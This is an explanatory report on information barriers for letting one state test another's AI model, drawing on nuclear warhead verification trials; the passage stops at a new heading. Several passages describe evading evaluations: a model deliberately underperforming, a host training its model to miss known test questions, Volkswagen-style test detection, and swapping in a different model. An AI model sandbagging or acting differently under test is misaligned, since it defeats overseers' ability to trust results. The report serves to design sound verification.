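# Information barriers for testing AI models between states

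## What an information barrier is and why AI tests between states need one

An information barrier is equipment and procedures that process a secret measurement and release only the kind of answer that both sides agreed on beforehand and neither regards as secret, usually "pass" or "fail". Arms-control specialists developed the idea for nuclear warheads, so that an inspector could confirm something about a warhead without learning its design. The same idea might let one state test another state's AI model and get a result it has reason to believe, while the model stays secret.

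A testing tool has to work on the AI model itself to produce a true result, but a tool with that access might also be used to steal the model. Arms control faced the same conflict long before AI. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the situation in early 1963, when Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests and Washington was asking for seven. Seismology could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit in person, which also gave them a chance to spy. The two governments disagreed about other things too, but the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

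A leak can give away more of an AI model than of a warhead. Someone who learns a warhead's design still has to build it, but anyone who copies the numbers inside an AI model has the model itself and needs only enough chips to run it.

### An invented case

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will deploy an AI model that contains too much knowledge about making weapons. One of them has trained a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte (8 bits). The whole model is therefore a one-terabyte file, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

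The other state has written 2,000 questions on weapons knowledge and has shown them to nobody. The model passes if it answers fewer than 20% of them correctly, which means 399 or fewer. (The questions have to call for written answers. On multiple choice with four options, a model that guessed blindly would get about 500 right and fail.)

A model passes these tests by doing badly, so the state that owns it gains if it looks ignorant. The testing state should learn only whether the model passed.

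### The terms

The *host* is the state that owns the model. The *inspector* is the state or international body that wants a true answer about the model. The *weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, in this case the trillion parameters. The *test harness* is the software that sends the questions to the model, collects its answers and scores them. The harness handles both sides' secrets at once during the test, so both sides have reason to distrust it.

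In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) set three conditions for such a test: the inspector must be confident that the model under test is the model of interest, both sides must be able to protect their sensitive information, and the test must measure the property it is supposed to measure. They regard the first two as mostly narrow technical problems, and the third as a long scientific project that secure equipment does not help solve. For example, a model that deliberately underperforms would still pass the test even if the information barrier worked perfectly.

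The basic tool for the first condition is a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes and does not reveal the file's contents. If the host's terabyte has the same hash on the day of the test and on the day of deployment, it has not changed. Scher and Thiergart add that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release, in which case the hashes will not match even if the change is harmless. They suggest using tamper-proof records of changes to show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. A matching hash is also reliable only if the machine that computed it is, because a host with full control of the machine could report any hash it liked.

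A *zero-knowledge proof* goes further by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, an inspector could verify the statement "the model with this hash answered fewer than 400 of these questions correctly" without seeing the model's weights. Daley points out that such a protocol can limit what its own transcript reveals, but it cannot settle how much remaining risk Washington or Beijing should accept, or who should judge ambiguous evidence.

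Two more words have narrower meanings in this field than in everyday computer security. *Certification* is the host's check that the equipment cannot reveal secrets. *Authentication* is the inspector's check that the equipment works as agreed and that its answer is true. Making one check easier tends to make the other harder. A test machine that the host designed, built and guarded would be easy to certify but close to worthless to the inspector. If the inspector built it instead, it would be easy to authenticate, but the host would have to worry about what else was inside.

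### What each side has to hide

Most writing on outside testing of AI treats secrecy as the developer's problem. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that the tester has secrets too, and that neglecting them undermines the test. They were thinking mainly of companies and outside auditors, but their inventory carries over to states with few changes:

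| Whose secret | What it is | What the other side could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Weights | The model itself |
| Host | Architecture: the number, size and kinds of layers in the model | Design advances that give the same performance for less computing power |
| Host | Inference code: the software that runs the model and selects its answers | Ways to get better answers from the same weights |
| Host | Training data and methods | Expensive data and know-how, and perhaps evidence of copyright or privacy violations |
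| Host | Revealing outputs, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, or its internal activity | Clues to the architecture, and possibly material for reconstructing the model |
| Host | Details of safeguards | Easier ways around them |
| Inspector | Unpublished questions | The chance to train a model on them, and whatever weapons knowledge they contain |
| Inspector | Scoring methods | A narrow target to aim at in place of the real property |

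The other side needs some of these secrets. An inspector measuring what a model can do would want a version without safeguards, because a model trained to refuse questions about weapons will score close to zero however much it knows. Hosts guard that version with particular care because it will not refuse harmful requests, whoever makes them.

Bucknall and colleagues put this overlap into set notation. Let P stand for the information a party wants to keep from the other, and R for the information a party requires from the other. There is a mutual privacy problem when both of these hold:

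P(host) ∩ R(inspector) ≠ ∅

P(inspector) ∩ R(host) ≠ ∅

The inspector needs access to something the host wants to hide. The host needs assurance that the inspector is staying within the agreed limits and not using its questions to extract the model's architecture. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch everything the inspector does, but this would reveal the questions, which the inspector wants to hide.

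Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as a kind of information, and an information barrier relies on this. The inspector can do without the weights if it gets an answer it has reason to trust, and the host can let the questions go unread if it is satisfied that only "pass" or "fail" will come out. The equipment therefore reduces each side's R while leaving its P unchanged.

One reasonable objection to keeping the questions secret is that a developer knows its own model best and can help a tester who shares the plan. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it could have helped the group now called METR find more in an audit of one of its models if it had known more about the group's approach. They reply that deeper access and better documentation can give a tester much of the same benefit, though the tester will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knew. The objection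 is weaker still between rival states. In the invented case, the host wants a low score, so its advice on how to draw out the model's knowledge would be of little use.

### Why the usual arrangements fail between rivals

Outside testers today mostly work by remote access. The model stays on the developer's machines, and the tester sends questions over a connection that the developer runs. This protects the weights well but also lets the developer record every question. Some developers promise some customers that they will retain no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a tester could verify this. Test designers already act on that doubt. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" version and kept the fully private set away from the company's servers.

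The exposure is worse for 2,000 questions on weapons, for two reasons given in *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026). First, a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself require such knowledge, so the host would gain some of the inspector's expertise. Second, a host that has seen the questions could train its model to get exactly those 2,000 wrong while leaving the rest of its weapons knowledge in place.

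Volkswagen did something comparable in car emissions tests. Its software recognised the official test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and ran the emission controls properly only during the test. Bucknall and colleagues note that an AI developer could do this more easily, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. It could even connect the inspector to a different model.

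Handing over the weights would solve all of this for the inspector, which could run its questions in private, as often as it liked, on a file it could hash for itself. But the inspector would then have a copy of the host's model, and no treaty clause could guarantee that it deleted the copy.

Inspectors could sit beside the host's engineers and watch the test. Scher and Thiergart consider this better than letting the host report its own results, which they say provides very little confidence. But inspectors remember what they see. Harack says both sides can examine a program down to the byte to confirm that it retains and transmits nothing extra, which is impossible with a human inspector.

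A neutral third party could hold both states' secrets and announce the result, if the two states could agree on one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* cites the difficulty of finding an auditor everyone trusts as a reason to consider hardware. Scher and Thiergart also list the option of stealing the model through cyber espionage and testing the copy, which would give the inspector an answer but is what the host fears most.

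With an information barrier, the two sides agree on the software, each supplies its secret, and the equipment returns only the result. Modern AI chips already have a feature for this, confidential computing, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes as running "mutually reviewable code on mutually private inputs". The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have shown that it can work between parties on generally good terms. The Board warns that the protection probably would not withstand every attack a state could mount, and Harack likewise thinks it would be unwise to rely on today's versions if the United States or China tried hard to break them.

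Company testing has never faced that kind of opponent. Scher and Thiergart observe that outside evaluations currently depend almost entirely on trust that developers are not acting as adversaries. They expect that if existing chips turn out to have unfixable flaws, it could take several years to get two seemingly simple guarantees: that the right model is being tested and that nothing leaks.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

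The European Union has gone furthest in making outside testing compulsory. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the EU's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether its provider is complying when other information is insufficient. The Commission can request access, including to source code, and can fine a provider that refuses.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows that access to include the weights, the machines that host the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It also addresses both halves of the mutual privacy problem through legal requirements. Outside experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission may require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the testers do.

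These rules can apply to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, so they are the closest thing yet to one jurisdiction testing another's AI. They work, to the extent they do, because the Commission has power over the provider. The provider has to trust the experts to be discreet, and the Commission has to trust that logging is really off. Both can turn to courts and fines if that trust is broken, but one state cannot use fines to make another switch off its logs.

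In the United States the commitments are voluntary. Six companies that signed the White House's AI accord in September (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired by a company at its own government's urging is also very different from a foreign inspector.

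No agreement between states appears to provide for such inspectors yet. The closest texts stop short:

- In September 2026 leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to consider a new body that would, among other things, verify compliance. The United States and China did not sign, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.
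- Nine governments and nine companies signed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. Developers promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "as appropriate", and no government takes on a duty to let another government test anything. The United States and China are missing here too.
- Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports. In November their leaders agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how that will work, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out.

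Access to AI models is sensitive even between close allies. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, and reversed that position only in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Researchers from the two main rivals, the United States and China, have at least started working on the problem together, along with others. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) examines how to turn goals for AI into claims that someone could check. It finds that the available mechanisms vary in maturity, and that arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing.

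## What nuclear inspectors built and how well it worked

Plutonium gives off neutrons and gamma rays, which pass through the walls of a storage container. An inspector can therefore find out what is in the container without opening it. But the same radiation also carries information about how the weapon inside is made, which the host wants to keep secret.

Inspectors can identify the material by its gamma rays. Plutonium comes in several isotopes, versions of the element whose nuclei contain different numbers of neutrons. Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own fixed energies, so a spectrum, a chart of how many rays arrived at each energy, shows which isotopes are present. Weapons plutonium is mostly plutonium-239 with a little plutonium-240. *Technical Statement of Work for the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues, 2001) includes the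 spectrum of a non-secret American sample that was 93.5% plutonium-239 and 6.0% plutonium-240.

A host may regard the exact mix in its warheads as secret, and *Estimering av fissilt materiale i kjernevåpen basert på passive gamma- og nøytronmålinger* (Haugstad, 2012) calculates what else their radiation reveals. Plutonium absorbs most of its own gamma rays, so the ones that escape come from a thin outer layer, and their number depends on the core's surface area. A physicist who counts them from a known distance can estimate the outer radius of the weapon's core. With neutron readings as well, the physicist can work out the mass of each main isotope and, if the core is a hollow sphere, the thickness of the shell.

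A complete weapon presents the opposite problem, because the explosive and other layers around the core absorb gamma rays. With a bomb like the one the United States dropped on Nagasaki, an ideal detector would take about 100,000 hours, or eleven years, to register a single gamma ray at one of plutonium-239's characteristic energies. More recent designs let far more through, but an inspector would have to know what the layers are to correct for them, and the host will not describe them. Haugstad concluded that estimating mass from gamma rays only makes sense once the core is bare, which is also when the radiation reveals the most.

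An AI model's next-word probabilities are double-edged in the same way.

### One measurement, from detector to light

Suppose the host presents a sealed container and declares that it holds weapons plutonium. In the system that MacArthur and colleagues specified, the gamma-ray measurement would go like this:

1. A gamma ray enters a crystal of very pure germanium, at about −173 °C, and frees electric charge in proportion to the energy it loses there.
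2. The electronics turn the charge into a pulse, measure the pulse's height and add one to the count for that energy. After enough rays, the counts form a spectrum.
3. The software analyses only the part between 630 and 670 kiloelectronvolts (keV, a unit of energy). Rays in this range get through thick containers, and the only plutonium isotopes they carry information about are 239 and 240.
4. The software subtracts the smooth background, separates the overlapping peaks and totals the counts in two of them, one at 642.5 keV from plutonium-240 and one at 646.0 keV from plutonium-239.
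5. It corrects for how readily each isotope emits at its energy, then divides. For a sample like the American one, the result would be 6.0 ÷ 93.5, or about 0.064.
6. A separate computer compares the ratio with 0.1, the limit below which the United States and Russia had agreed to treat plutonium as weapons-quality. It sends a yes or no to the display, and the equipment erases the measurement.

The inspector sees a green light, and would see the same green light if the ratio were 0.09.

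### The Trilateral Initiative and the Mayak system

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the world's nuclear inspectorate, ran the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. According to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), they wanted to demonstrate practical ways for the agency to verify plutonium and uranium from weapons while the material was still in secret forms. The agency's inspectors could not measure such pieces and read the results directly.

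American and Russian specialists had been looking for suitable measurements since 1994. *Gamma Ray Measurement Information Barriers for the FMTT Demonstration System* credits the American approach to barriers partly to Russian delegates in the Trilateral Initiative and in separate talks about a storage site at Mayak, in Russia. The Americans showed a working prototype to a Russian delegation in August 2000.

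The Mayak store was for plutonium from dismantled weapons. A Pentagon programme for reducing the dangers of former Soviet weapons wanted a way to check randomly chosen containers there, and in June 2001 MacArthur and colleagues completed the specification. It had four tests:

| Attribute | What the equipment measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium is present | Gamma rays at 646.0 and 658.9 keV | Both peaks appear |
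| The plutonium is weapons-quality | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | 0.1 or less |
| There is enough of it | Neutrons, combined with the ratio | A percentage of the declared mass, still to be agreed |
| It is metal | Three indicators from neutrons | Partly fixed, partly dependent on the final detector |

The equipment needs to measure both kinds of radiation for the mass test. Plutonium-240 nuclei split spontaneously at a steady rate of 473.5 times a second per gram, and each split releases several neutrons at once. Detectors around the container count how often neutrons arrive singly, in pairs and in threes. From these three counts, the equipment can calculate the rate of spontaneous splitting, the extent to which neutrons multiply by setting off further splits, and the share of neutrons that come from other reactions.

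For example, 4 kilograms of plutonium with 6% plutonium-240 contains 240 grams of that isotope, which would produce about 114,000 spontaneous fissions a second. Measuring that rate gives the mass of plutonium-240, and the isotope ratio from the gamma rays then gives the total mass of plutonium.

The metal test is less clear-cut. MacArthur and colleagues list eight possible combinations of the three indicators and the conclusion to draw from each. Four of these conclusions are uncertain, with three described as "likely" and one as "indeterminate". If the equipment showed only a green or red light, the two sides would have to decide beforehand which colour to use for "likely metal".

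They also required the expected material to clear each threshold by three standard deviations, normally within an hour. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a genuine container with exactly that margin would fail a given test about once in 740 tries. The requirement does not limit how often the wrong material passes, which is the mistake an inspector would worry about more.

A Russian contractor was to build two identical systems, one for Mayak and one for Los Alamos, with shielding, automatic erasure and an open mode for non-secret samples. The specification is not evidence that anyone installed the system, and even at Mayak it would have checked plutonium that Russia had already removed from its warheads.

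### Britain and Norway build one together

The United States and Russia both knew how to make nuclear weapons before they began their project. In 2007 Britain started a similar project with Norway, the first time a nuclear-armed state had tried this kind of research with a non-nuclear one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Britain from helping Norway develop a nuclear weapon and Norway from accepting such help, so a leak could have broken the treaty as well as exposed a secret.

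*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the first results. The partners agreed on a single design and built two prototypes, one in each country. Each had a germanium detector and a battery-powered electronic unit that showed a green or red light and immediately deleted its data. The partners used ordinary commercial components and made the modules easy to swap, so that an inspector could ask for a replacement and take a part away to examine it. They considered joint design essential because a coloured light gives an inspector so little information.

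The partners used no plutonium in their first field test, in June 2009. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear-armed state dismantling one of its ten remaining "Odin" bombs, and Britain played the inspectors from non-nuclear "Luvania". The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope with no use as bomb fuel, and the partners wrote the software to recognise it. The dismantling took several days. Inspectors followed the sealed containers from stage to stage. They also swept the rooms for hidden radioactive material before and after the dismantling, which was very time-consuming.

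Both prototypes worked, but the test was easy in two respects. The software had to perform only part of the analysis that plutonium requires, and the inspectors did not authenticate the equipment the host supplied.

After 2010 the partners adapted the device to plutonium. It now checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. This is the inverse of the Mayak ratio, so a maximum of 0.1 for the Mayak ratio is equivalent to a minimum of 10 for this one. In autumn 2012 they took the device to Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and measured samples of several hundred grams with a range of ratios, while inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear authority, observed. They then made the analysis more accurate and tested the device again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples.

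The UK-Norway Initiative reported in 2015 that it had used these results to evaluate how often the device would wrongly pass or fail a sample in the laboratory. It did not publish the rates in that paper, but promised detailed technical reports later that year. The partners were more interested in how to interpret a green light when nobody outside the host's government knows the object's true ratio.

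They also wrote two versions of the software that performed the same calculation, to find out which one an inspector could authenticate more easily. One was in Ada, a programming language that is fairly easy to read. However, a complicated program called a compiler has to turn Ada into the binary code that the device runs, so the inspector has to trust the compiler too. The other was in assembly code, which is tedious to read but much closer to binary, so it needs only a simpler translator. By 2015, the partners had not announced which version was easier to authenticate.

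Publishing the algorithm let other researchers look for weaknesses in it. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK*, reran it on plutonium data from the device's development. They found some discrepancies in how it separated the peaks, and thought its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. They also examined how other radioactive sources could spoil the result.

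*Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) then applied the method to used reactor fuel, which contains many other radioactive nuclei. The ratios agreed well with those from an established program, with some discrepancies that the researchers attributed partly to those other nuclei. These preliminary findings help locate weak points, but they cannot replace error rates.

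### What happens when the host withholds details

In December 2010 the partners tried the exercise with a less helpful host. Britain now played Torland, in a low-security building at an Atomic Weapons Establishment site, and Norwegian experts played the inspectors. The planners told the British team to put security first and to react to requests without volunteering anything. The inspectors had to get to know a storage building and work out, among other things, how they might use a radiation detector with an information barrier there.

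The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012) reports that Torland would not release maps or building plans, because the layout was part of the site's security. For the same reason, Torland would not explain how the weapon's container was made. It worried that letting the inspectors measure background radiation might hint at other work in the building. It also insisted on supplying and operating all the equipment.

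Torland had a sensible reason for each decision, but an inspector needs those details to judge a radiation measurement, because the container absorbs some of the radiation and anything radioactive nearby can add more. The Norwegians could not tell whether Torland could fake the measurement, so they never arrived at a suitable plan for making it. Reistad and colleagues later found that the algorithm's designers had neglected background radiation, which had worried Torland in 2010.

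Smaller things went wrong too. Torland allowed four inspectors at a time into "the facility" for 75 minutes. The inspectors thought this meant the room with the container, but the hosts meant the whole building, so changing into protective clothing used up much of the visit. A procedure for choosing container seals at random worked better. The inspectors took one set home to take apart, and Torland's staff applied another, but both sides still lost sight of the seals at times.

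The inspectors completed their tasks but had low confidence in the results, lower than in 2008 and 2009, when the planners had told both teams to cooperate. The planners had made security as intrusive as they could, so the exercise was not typical of inspections, though it was closer to what rivals might expect. A state that lets an inspector test its AI model would have similar reasons to hide the layout of the data centre, the network and whatever else is running there.

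The partners concluded that both sides should agree on terms, access and procedures well before a visit, and that inspectors would probably need several visits to learn how the site works. They also distinguished trust from confidence. Two states that trust each other very little may still be confident of catching a breach, and a good inspection system should give them that confidence. The 2010 exercise shows how hard this is, because confidence fell as soon as the host stopped being helpful.

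At a workshop in 2011, delegates from 12 non-nuclear states and the United States discussed another difficulty with information barriers. A device can report that an object has the right ratio of isotopes, but the inspector also needs to know that the object is the weapon the host declared. An inspector testing an AI model likewise first needs to know that it is the model the host declared.

### Trials on real warheads

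The United States, unlike Norway, could take part in measurements that might reveal a warhead's design, because a 1958 agreement allows it to exchange secret nuclear weapons information with Britain. If a barrier failed during a trial, it would not reveal secrets to anyone who wasn't allowed to see them. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is in charge of American warheads, describes joint work from 2000 to 2015, including measurements on actual warheads and their components starting in April 2001.

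Several techniques could confirm particular attributes of an object in a sealed container, but none could confirm every attribute that a future agreement might require. Combining techniques gave a much stronger check, especially when specialists also sent radiation into the object and studied what came back, but it also raised the risk of releasing secrets. In one 2008 exercise, a physicist from Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, did the work of an electronic barrier by hand.

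The agency also explains that confirming plutonium is in a container is easier than confirming that there is none. To confirm that it is there, an inspector needs only a signal above an agreed level. The lack of a signal does not prove that the container has no plutonium, because shielding can hide the signal. Confirming that all the plutonium from a warhead ended up in one particular container may be hardest of all.

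The Mayak and UK-Norway devices had the easier task of confirming that the host had a certain material. In the hypothetical AI case, the host must show that a model lacks certain knowledge, which is harder because a model can hide what it knows, much as shielding can hide plutonium from a detector.

One American device from these trials has published accuracy figures. Specialists at Livermore built it from the Fission Meter, a portable neutron counter for finding illicit nuclear material, by writing software that showed only whether the mass of plutonium-240 was above or below a threshold. The device correctly assessed an unknown test object in England in 2011.

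Kerr, Decman and colleagues (2018) report in *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System* that the system's estimates were 30% too high in a larger trial in 2013. They had not found the cause, but the error was about the same at every distance, so they scaled the results down and got an average of 106 grams, give or take 10, for an object that contained 105 grams.

The specialists could make that correction because they saw the numbers and knew the true mass. In a real inspection they would have seen only "pass" or "fail". Kerr and colleagues give 25 grams of plutonium-240 as an example of a threshold. If readings were 30% too high, an object containing 20 grams would read as 26 and pass, and inspectors would have no reason to suspect a mistake. Both sides therefore need to test the equipment on objects whose properties they already know, under conditions close to those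 of the inspection.

The device was also unfinished as an information barrier. It kept a data file on the computer, and its designers had not yet dealt with certification, authentication or protecting the data behind the display. They had shown that commercial equipment could quickly produce a pass-or-fail answer, but not that either side of a treaty should accept it.

### Has a treaty ever used one?

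No treaty appears to have used an information barrier on warheads. The American and British trials took place under an agreement between allies to share secrets, and their exercises, like those of Britain and Norway, used invented treaties. In 2015 the UK-Norway Initiative still called its device a "research tool" and warned that several factors would make it hard to use in a real inspection. The American and British governments were more optimistic about the technology and judged warhead monitoring technically feasible, though they listed many unsolved problems of secrecy, access and law.

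Real agreements have included monitoring of nuclear material. From 1993 to 2013, for example, the United States bought reactor fuel that Russia had made by diluting uranium from its weapons stockpile, and had the right to monitor the dilution. This is a different task from confirming that a sealed object is a warhead.

The technology is only part of the explanation. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2010), in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, trace research on checking dismantlement back to an American field test in 1967, and note that governments' interest in inspection has risen and fallen since. The 1991 treaty between Washington and Moscow on strategic weapons had elaborate verification rules, the 2002 treaty had none, and the 2010 treaty had strict rules again. Engineers can work on a device in the meantime, but they cannot finish it until they know what a treaty will require it to check.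 Participants in the UK-Norway Initiative started with a mainly technical focus but came to the same view, and began to think of inspection as a system of many elements, each of which might be weak by itself.

The research effort has also been small. In *Disarmament Verification*, Reistad (2016) described the field as "scientifically unexplored", with few laboratories involved and few approaches tried. More recently, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports a laboratory demonstration in which a barrier made from analog circuits distinguished a hoax device from a reference copy.

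## Choosing the question: a threshold or a match with a reference model

The host and the inspector must agree on a question before anyone can build an information barrier to answer it. Arms-control specialists have used two kinds of test. An *attribute test* checks whether a measured property lies above or below an agreed threshold, as the British-Norwegian device did with its plutonium ratio. A *template test* checks whether an item matches a reference item that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors of AI models need both, because a host could submit one model for testing and use another.

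### A threshold that is safe to disclose

A threshold lets the host keep the true value secret. But Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, point out that a threshold too far from the true value no longer distinguishes warheads from other objects. They mention a project that considered a minimum of 500 grams of plutonium. They suggest its designers may have considered such a low threshold so that real warheads would pass even if undeclared shielding weakened the reading.

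The United States has declassified the statement that 4 kilograms is hypothetically enough for one nuclear explosive device, according to Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. An object containing one-eighth of that amount would pass a test with a 500-gram threshold. A system that Russian scientists demonstrated in 2009 used a 2-kilogram threshold, which excludes more fakes but also reveals more, since a host would accept it only if its warheads contained more than 2 kilograms.

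*Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018) argues that attributes broad enough to protect secrets will miss many hoaxes. For example, a few rough slabs of weapons plutonium could have the right mass and isotopes without being a weapon. Designers can add attributes to catch more of them. A Chinese system completed in 2011 checks six, including the plutonium's age and symmetry. But the host has to be willing to disclose every threshold.

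Attribute tests have practical advantages. The equipment stores no secret reference data, and both sides can try it out on non-secret objects. Yan and Glaser report broad agreement that attributes suit a mixture of weapon types with similar features, while templates suit large numbers of one type and are generally harder to cheat.

### Matching a reference item

Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser, in *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, describe a template device that they built at Princeton for $700 around a Red Pitaya, a small single-board computer. It works like this:

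1. Welding rods containing thorium sit around the detector and emit gamma rays at known energies. The device calibrates itself on two of these.
2. The operator puts the reference item in front of the detector. The device sorts the gamma rays into 2,500 energy bins and stores the spectrum as the template.
3. The operator swaps in the item under inspection, and the device records a second spectrum.
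4. For each energy, the software calculates what share of each spectrum's counts lies at or below it. It then finds the energy at which the two shares differ most.
5. If the largest difference is below 0.010, a light signals a match.

The Princeton team used a cobalt-60 source as the reference and measured it another 50 times, for a minute each. They then altered the item by placing a weak caesium-137 source nearby, which added about 7% to the count, and made 50 more measurements. The largest difference from the reference averaged 0.004 for the genuine item and 0.016 for the altered one, so a threshold of 0.010 separated them well. But 50 runs of each kind are too few to rule out an error rate of a few percent, and a warhead is a much more complicated source than the cobalt.

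Nobody has to declare what is inside the reference item, but the host has to keep the stored template secret, and the inspector has to be sure that the host has not replaced it. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, reduce the template to 12 numbers and punch them into a card. At each inspection the device displays the card's hash, so the inspector can check that it is the same card as before. The host also punches 208 arbitrary bits into the card. Without this padding, an inspector might guess likely values for the 12 numbers, hash each guess and look for a match.

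The device compares the new counts with the card using a standard statistical test. The threshold is set so that a genuine item would fail by chance about once in 1,000 tries. A 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball passed all 100 measurements. But that was one object compared with itself, and two warheads of the same type differ a little in age, material and manufacture. The two sides would have to negotiate how much difference to allow.

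### Comparing objects without recording the secret

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that never records the secret. Its detectors are tubes of gel filled with tiny liquid droplets. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, and the bubbles stay, so each tube keeps a running total. A row of tubes behind an object records a rough shadow of it, with fewer bubbles behind steel than behind a gap.

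For a warhead, that shadow would be secret, so the host first exposes the tubes to neutrons, out of the inspector's sight, to make up for what the warhead will block. Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 1,200 bubbles per tube. Where the genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons for 500 bubbles, the host preloads 700, and where it lets through enough for 900, the host preloads 300. After the measurement, every tube contains about 1,200 bubbles, the same as if nothing had been in the beam. The inspector already knew that number, and so learns only that the object matched.

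A dishonest host could preload tubes to suit a hoax, so the inspector decides at random which set of tubes goes behind which object. Suppose the host presents nine hoaxes alongside one genuine reference. It needs nine sets of tubes for the hoaxes and one for the reference, and the inspector has only a one-in-ten chance of putting that one set behind the reference. If a mismatch goes unnoticed with probability β, the host's chance of getting away with it among n objects, including the reference, is at most:

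1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With n = 10 and β = 0.1, that is 0.19, and further rounds of testing reduce it.

The experiment used aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. The matching arrangement showed only deviations that would often occur by chance, while three altered arrangements were unmistakable. In a fourth, aluminium replaced a single steel cube. A genuine object would show a deviation that large about 1.3% of the time, so the verdict would depend on the alarm threshold the two sides had set.

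This method protects only a host that preloads the tubes correctly. If the preload does not fit the object, some of the object's shape appears in the counts. This risk discourages cheating, but an honest host that makes a mistake would also leak information.

Fast-neutron measurements also don't distinguish isotopes well, so a shell made of the wrong plutonium might pass. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) proposes a method that can distinguish them, and *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2018) reports a test of it at MIT. A beam of high-energy photons passes through the object, where each isotope absorbs photons at its own set of energies. The remaining photons hit a foil containing the same isotopes, which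 absorbs some of them and re-emits them towards the detectors. Lead shielding blocks photons travelling directly from the object to the detectors.

The host makes the foil and does not disclose its thickness. In simplified form, the signal at one energy is:

signal = B × e^(−μD) × g(X)

Here B is the strength of the beam, μ is how strongly the isotope absorbs, D is the amount of the isotope in the warhead and X is the amount in the foil. The function g describes how the foil's response depends on X. An inspector who does not know X cannot work out D from one signal. But if the beam and foil stay the same for the reference and the candidate, dividing one signal by the other cancels B and g(X), leaving only the effect of any difference in D.

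Vavrek and colleagues used uranium plates as the genuine object and made hoaxes by replacing some or all of the uranium with lead. They expressed each mismatch in standard deviations, the difference between two signals divided by its uncertainty. The mismatch was 1.7 for the genuine candidate, between 7.9 and 10.7 for three all-lead hoaxes, and 4.6 for a hoax with half its uranium replaced. An alarm set at 3 would have caught every hoax. If the threshold were 5, an honest host would almost never set off the alarm, but the half-lead hoax would have passed.

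This method is not fully zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees spectra rather than just a "pass" or "fail". Each peak in a spectrum gives the inspector another equation, and together these may be enough to solve for D. Vavrek and colleagues suggest adding plates of warhead material in undisclosed amounts, so that an inspector could calculate only an upper limit.

Measuring from a single angle is not enough either. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) built a box whose measurements matched those of their reference cylinder from the front but differed at 45 and 90 degrees. The host supplies a new filter for each angle so that the inspector always has more unknowns than measurements.

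### The golden copy

All of these template methods need a genuine reference item, which specialists call the "golden copy" or "golden warhead". Hecla and Danagoulian describe how inspectors could obtain one by arriving unannounced at a missile base and picking a warhead at random from a deployed missile. That warhead is probably real, because the host's nuclear deterrent depends on having real warheads on its missiles. Both sides then guard it all the way to the inspection site. For more confidence, the inspectors can compare warheads taken from several missiles.

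If the golden copy (the reference warhead) is a fake, even perfect equipment will pass every similar fake and reject every real warhead. Vavrek and colleagues call the problem of confirming that the golden copy is real an open one, because a full solution would require classified knowledge of where a country's warheads have been and who has handled them.

### The same two tests for an AI model

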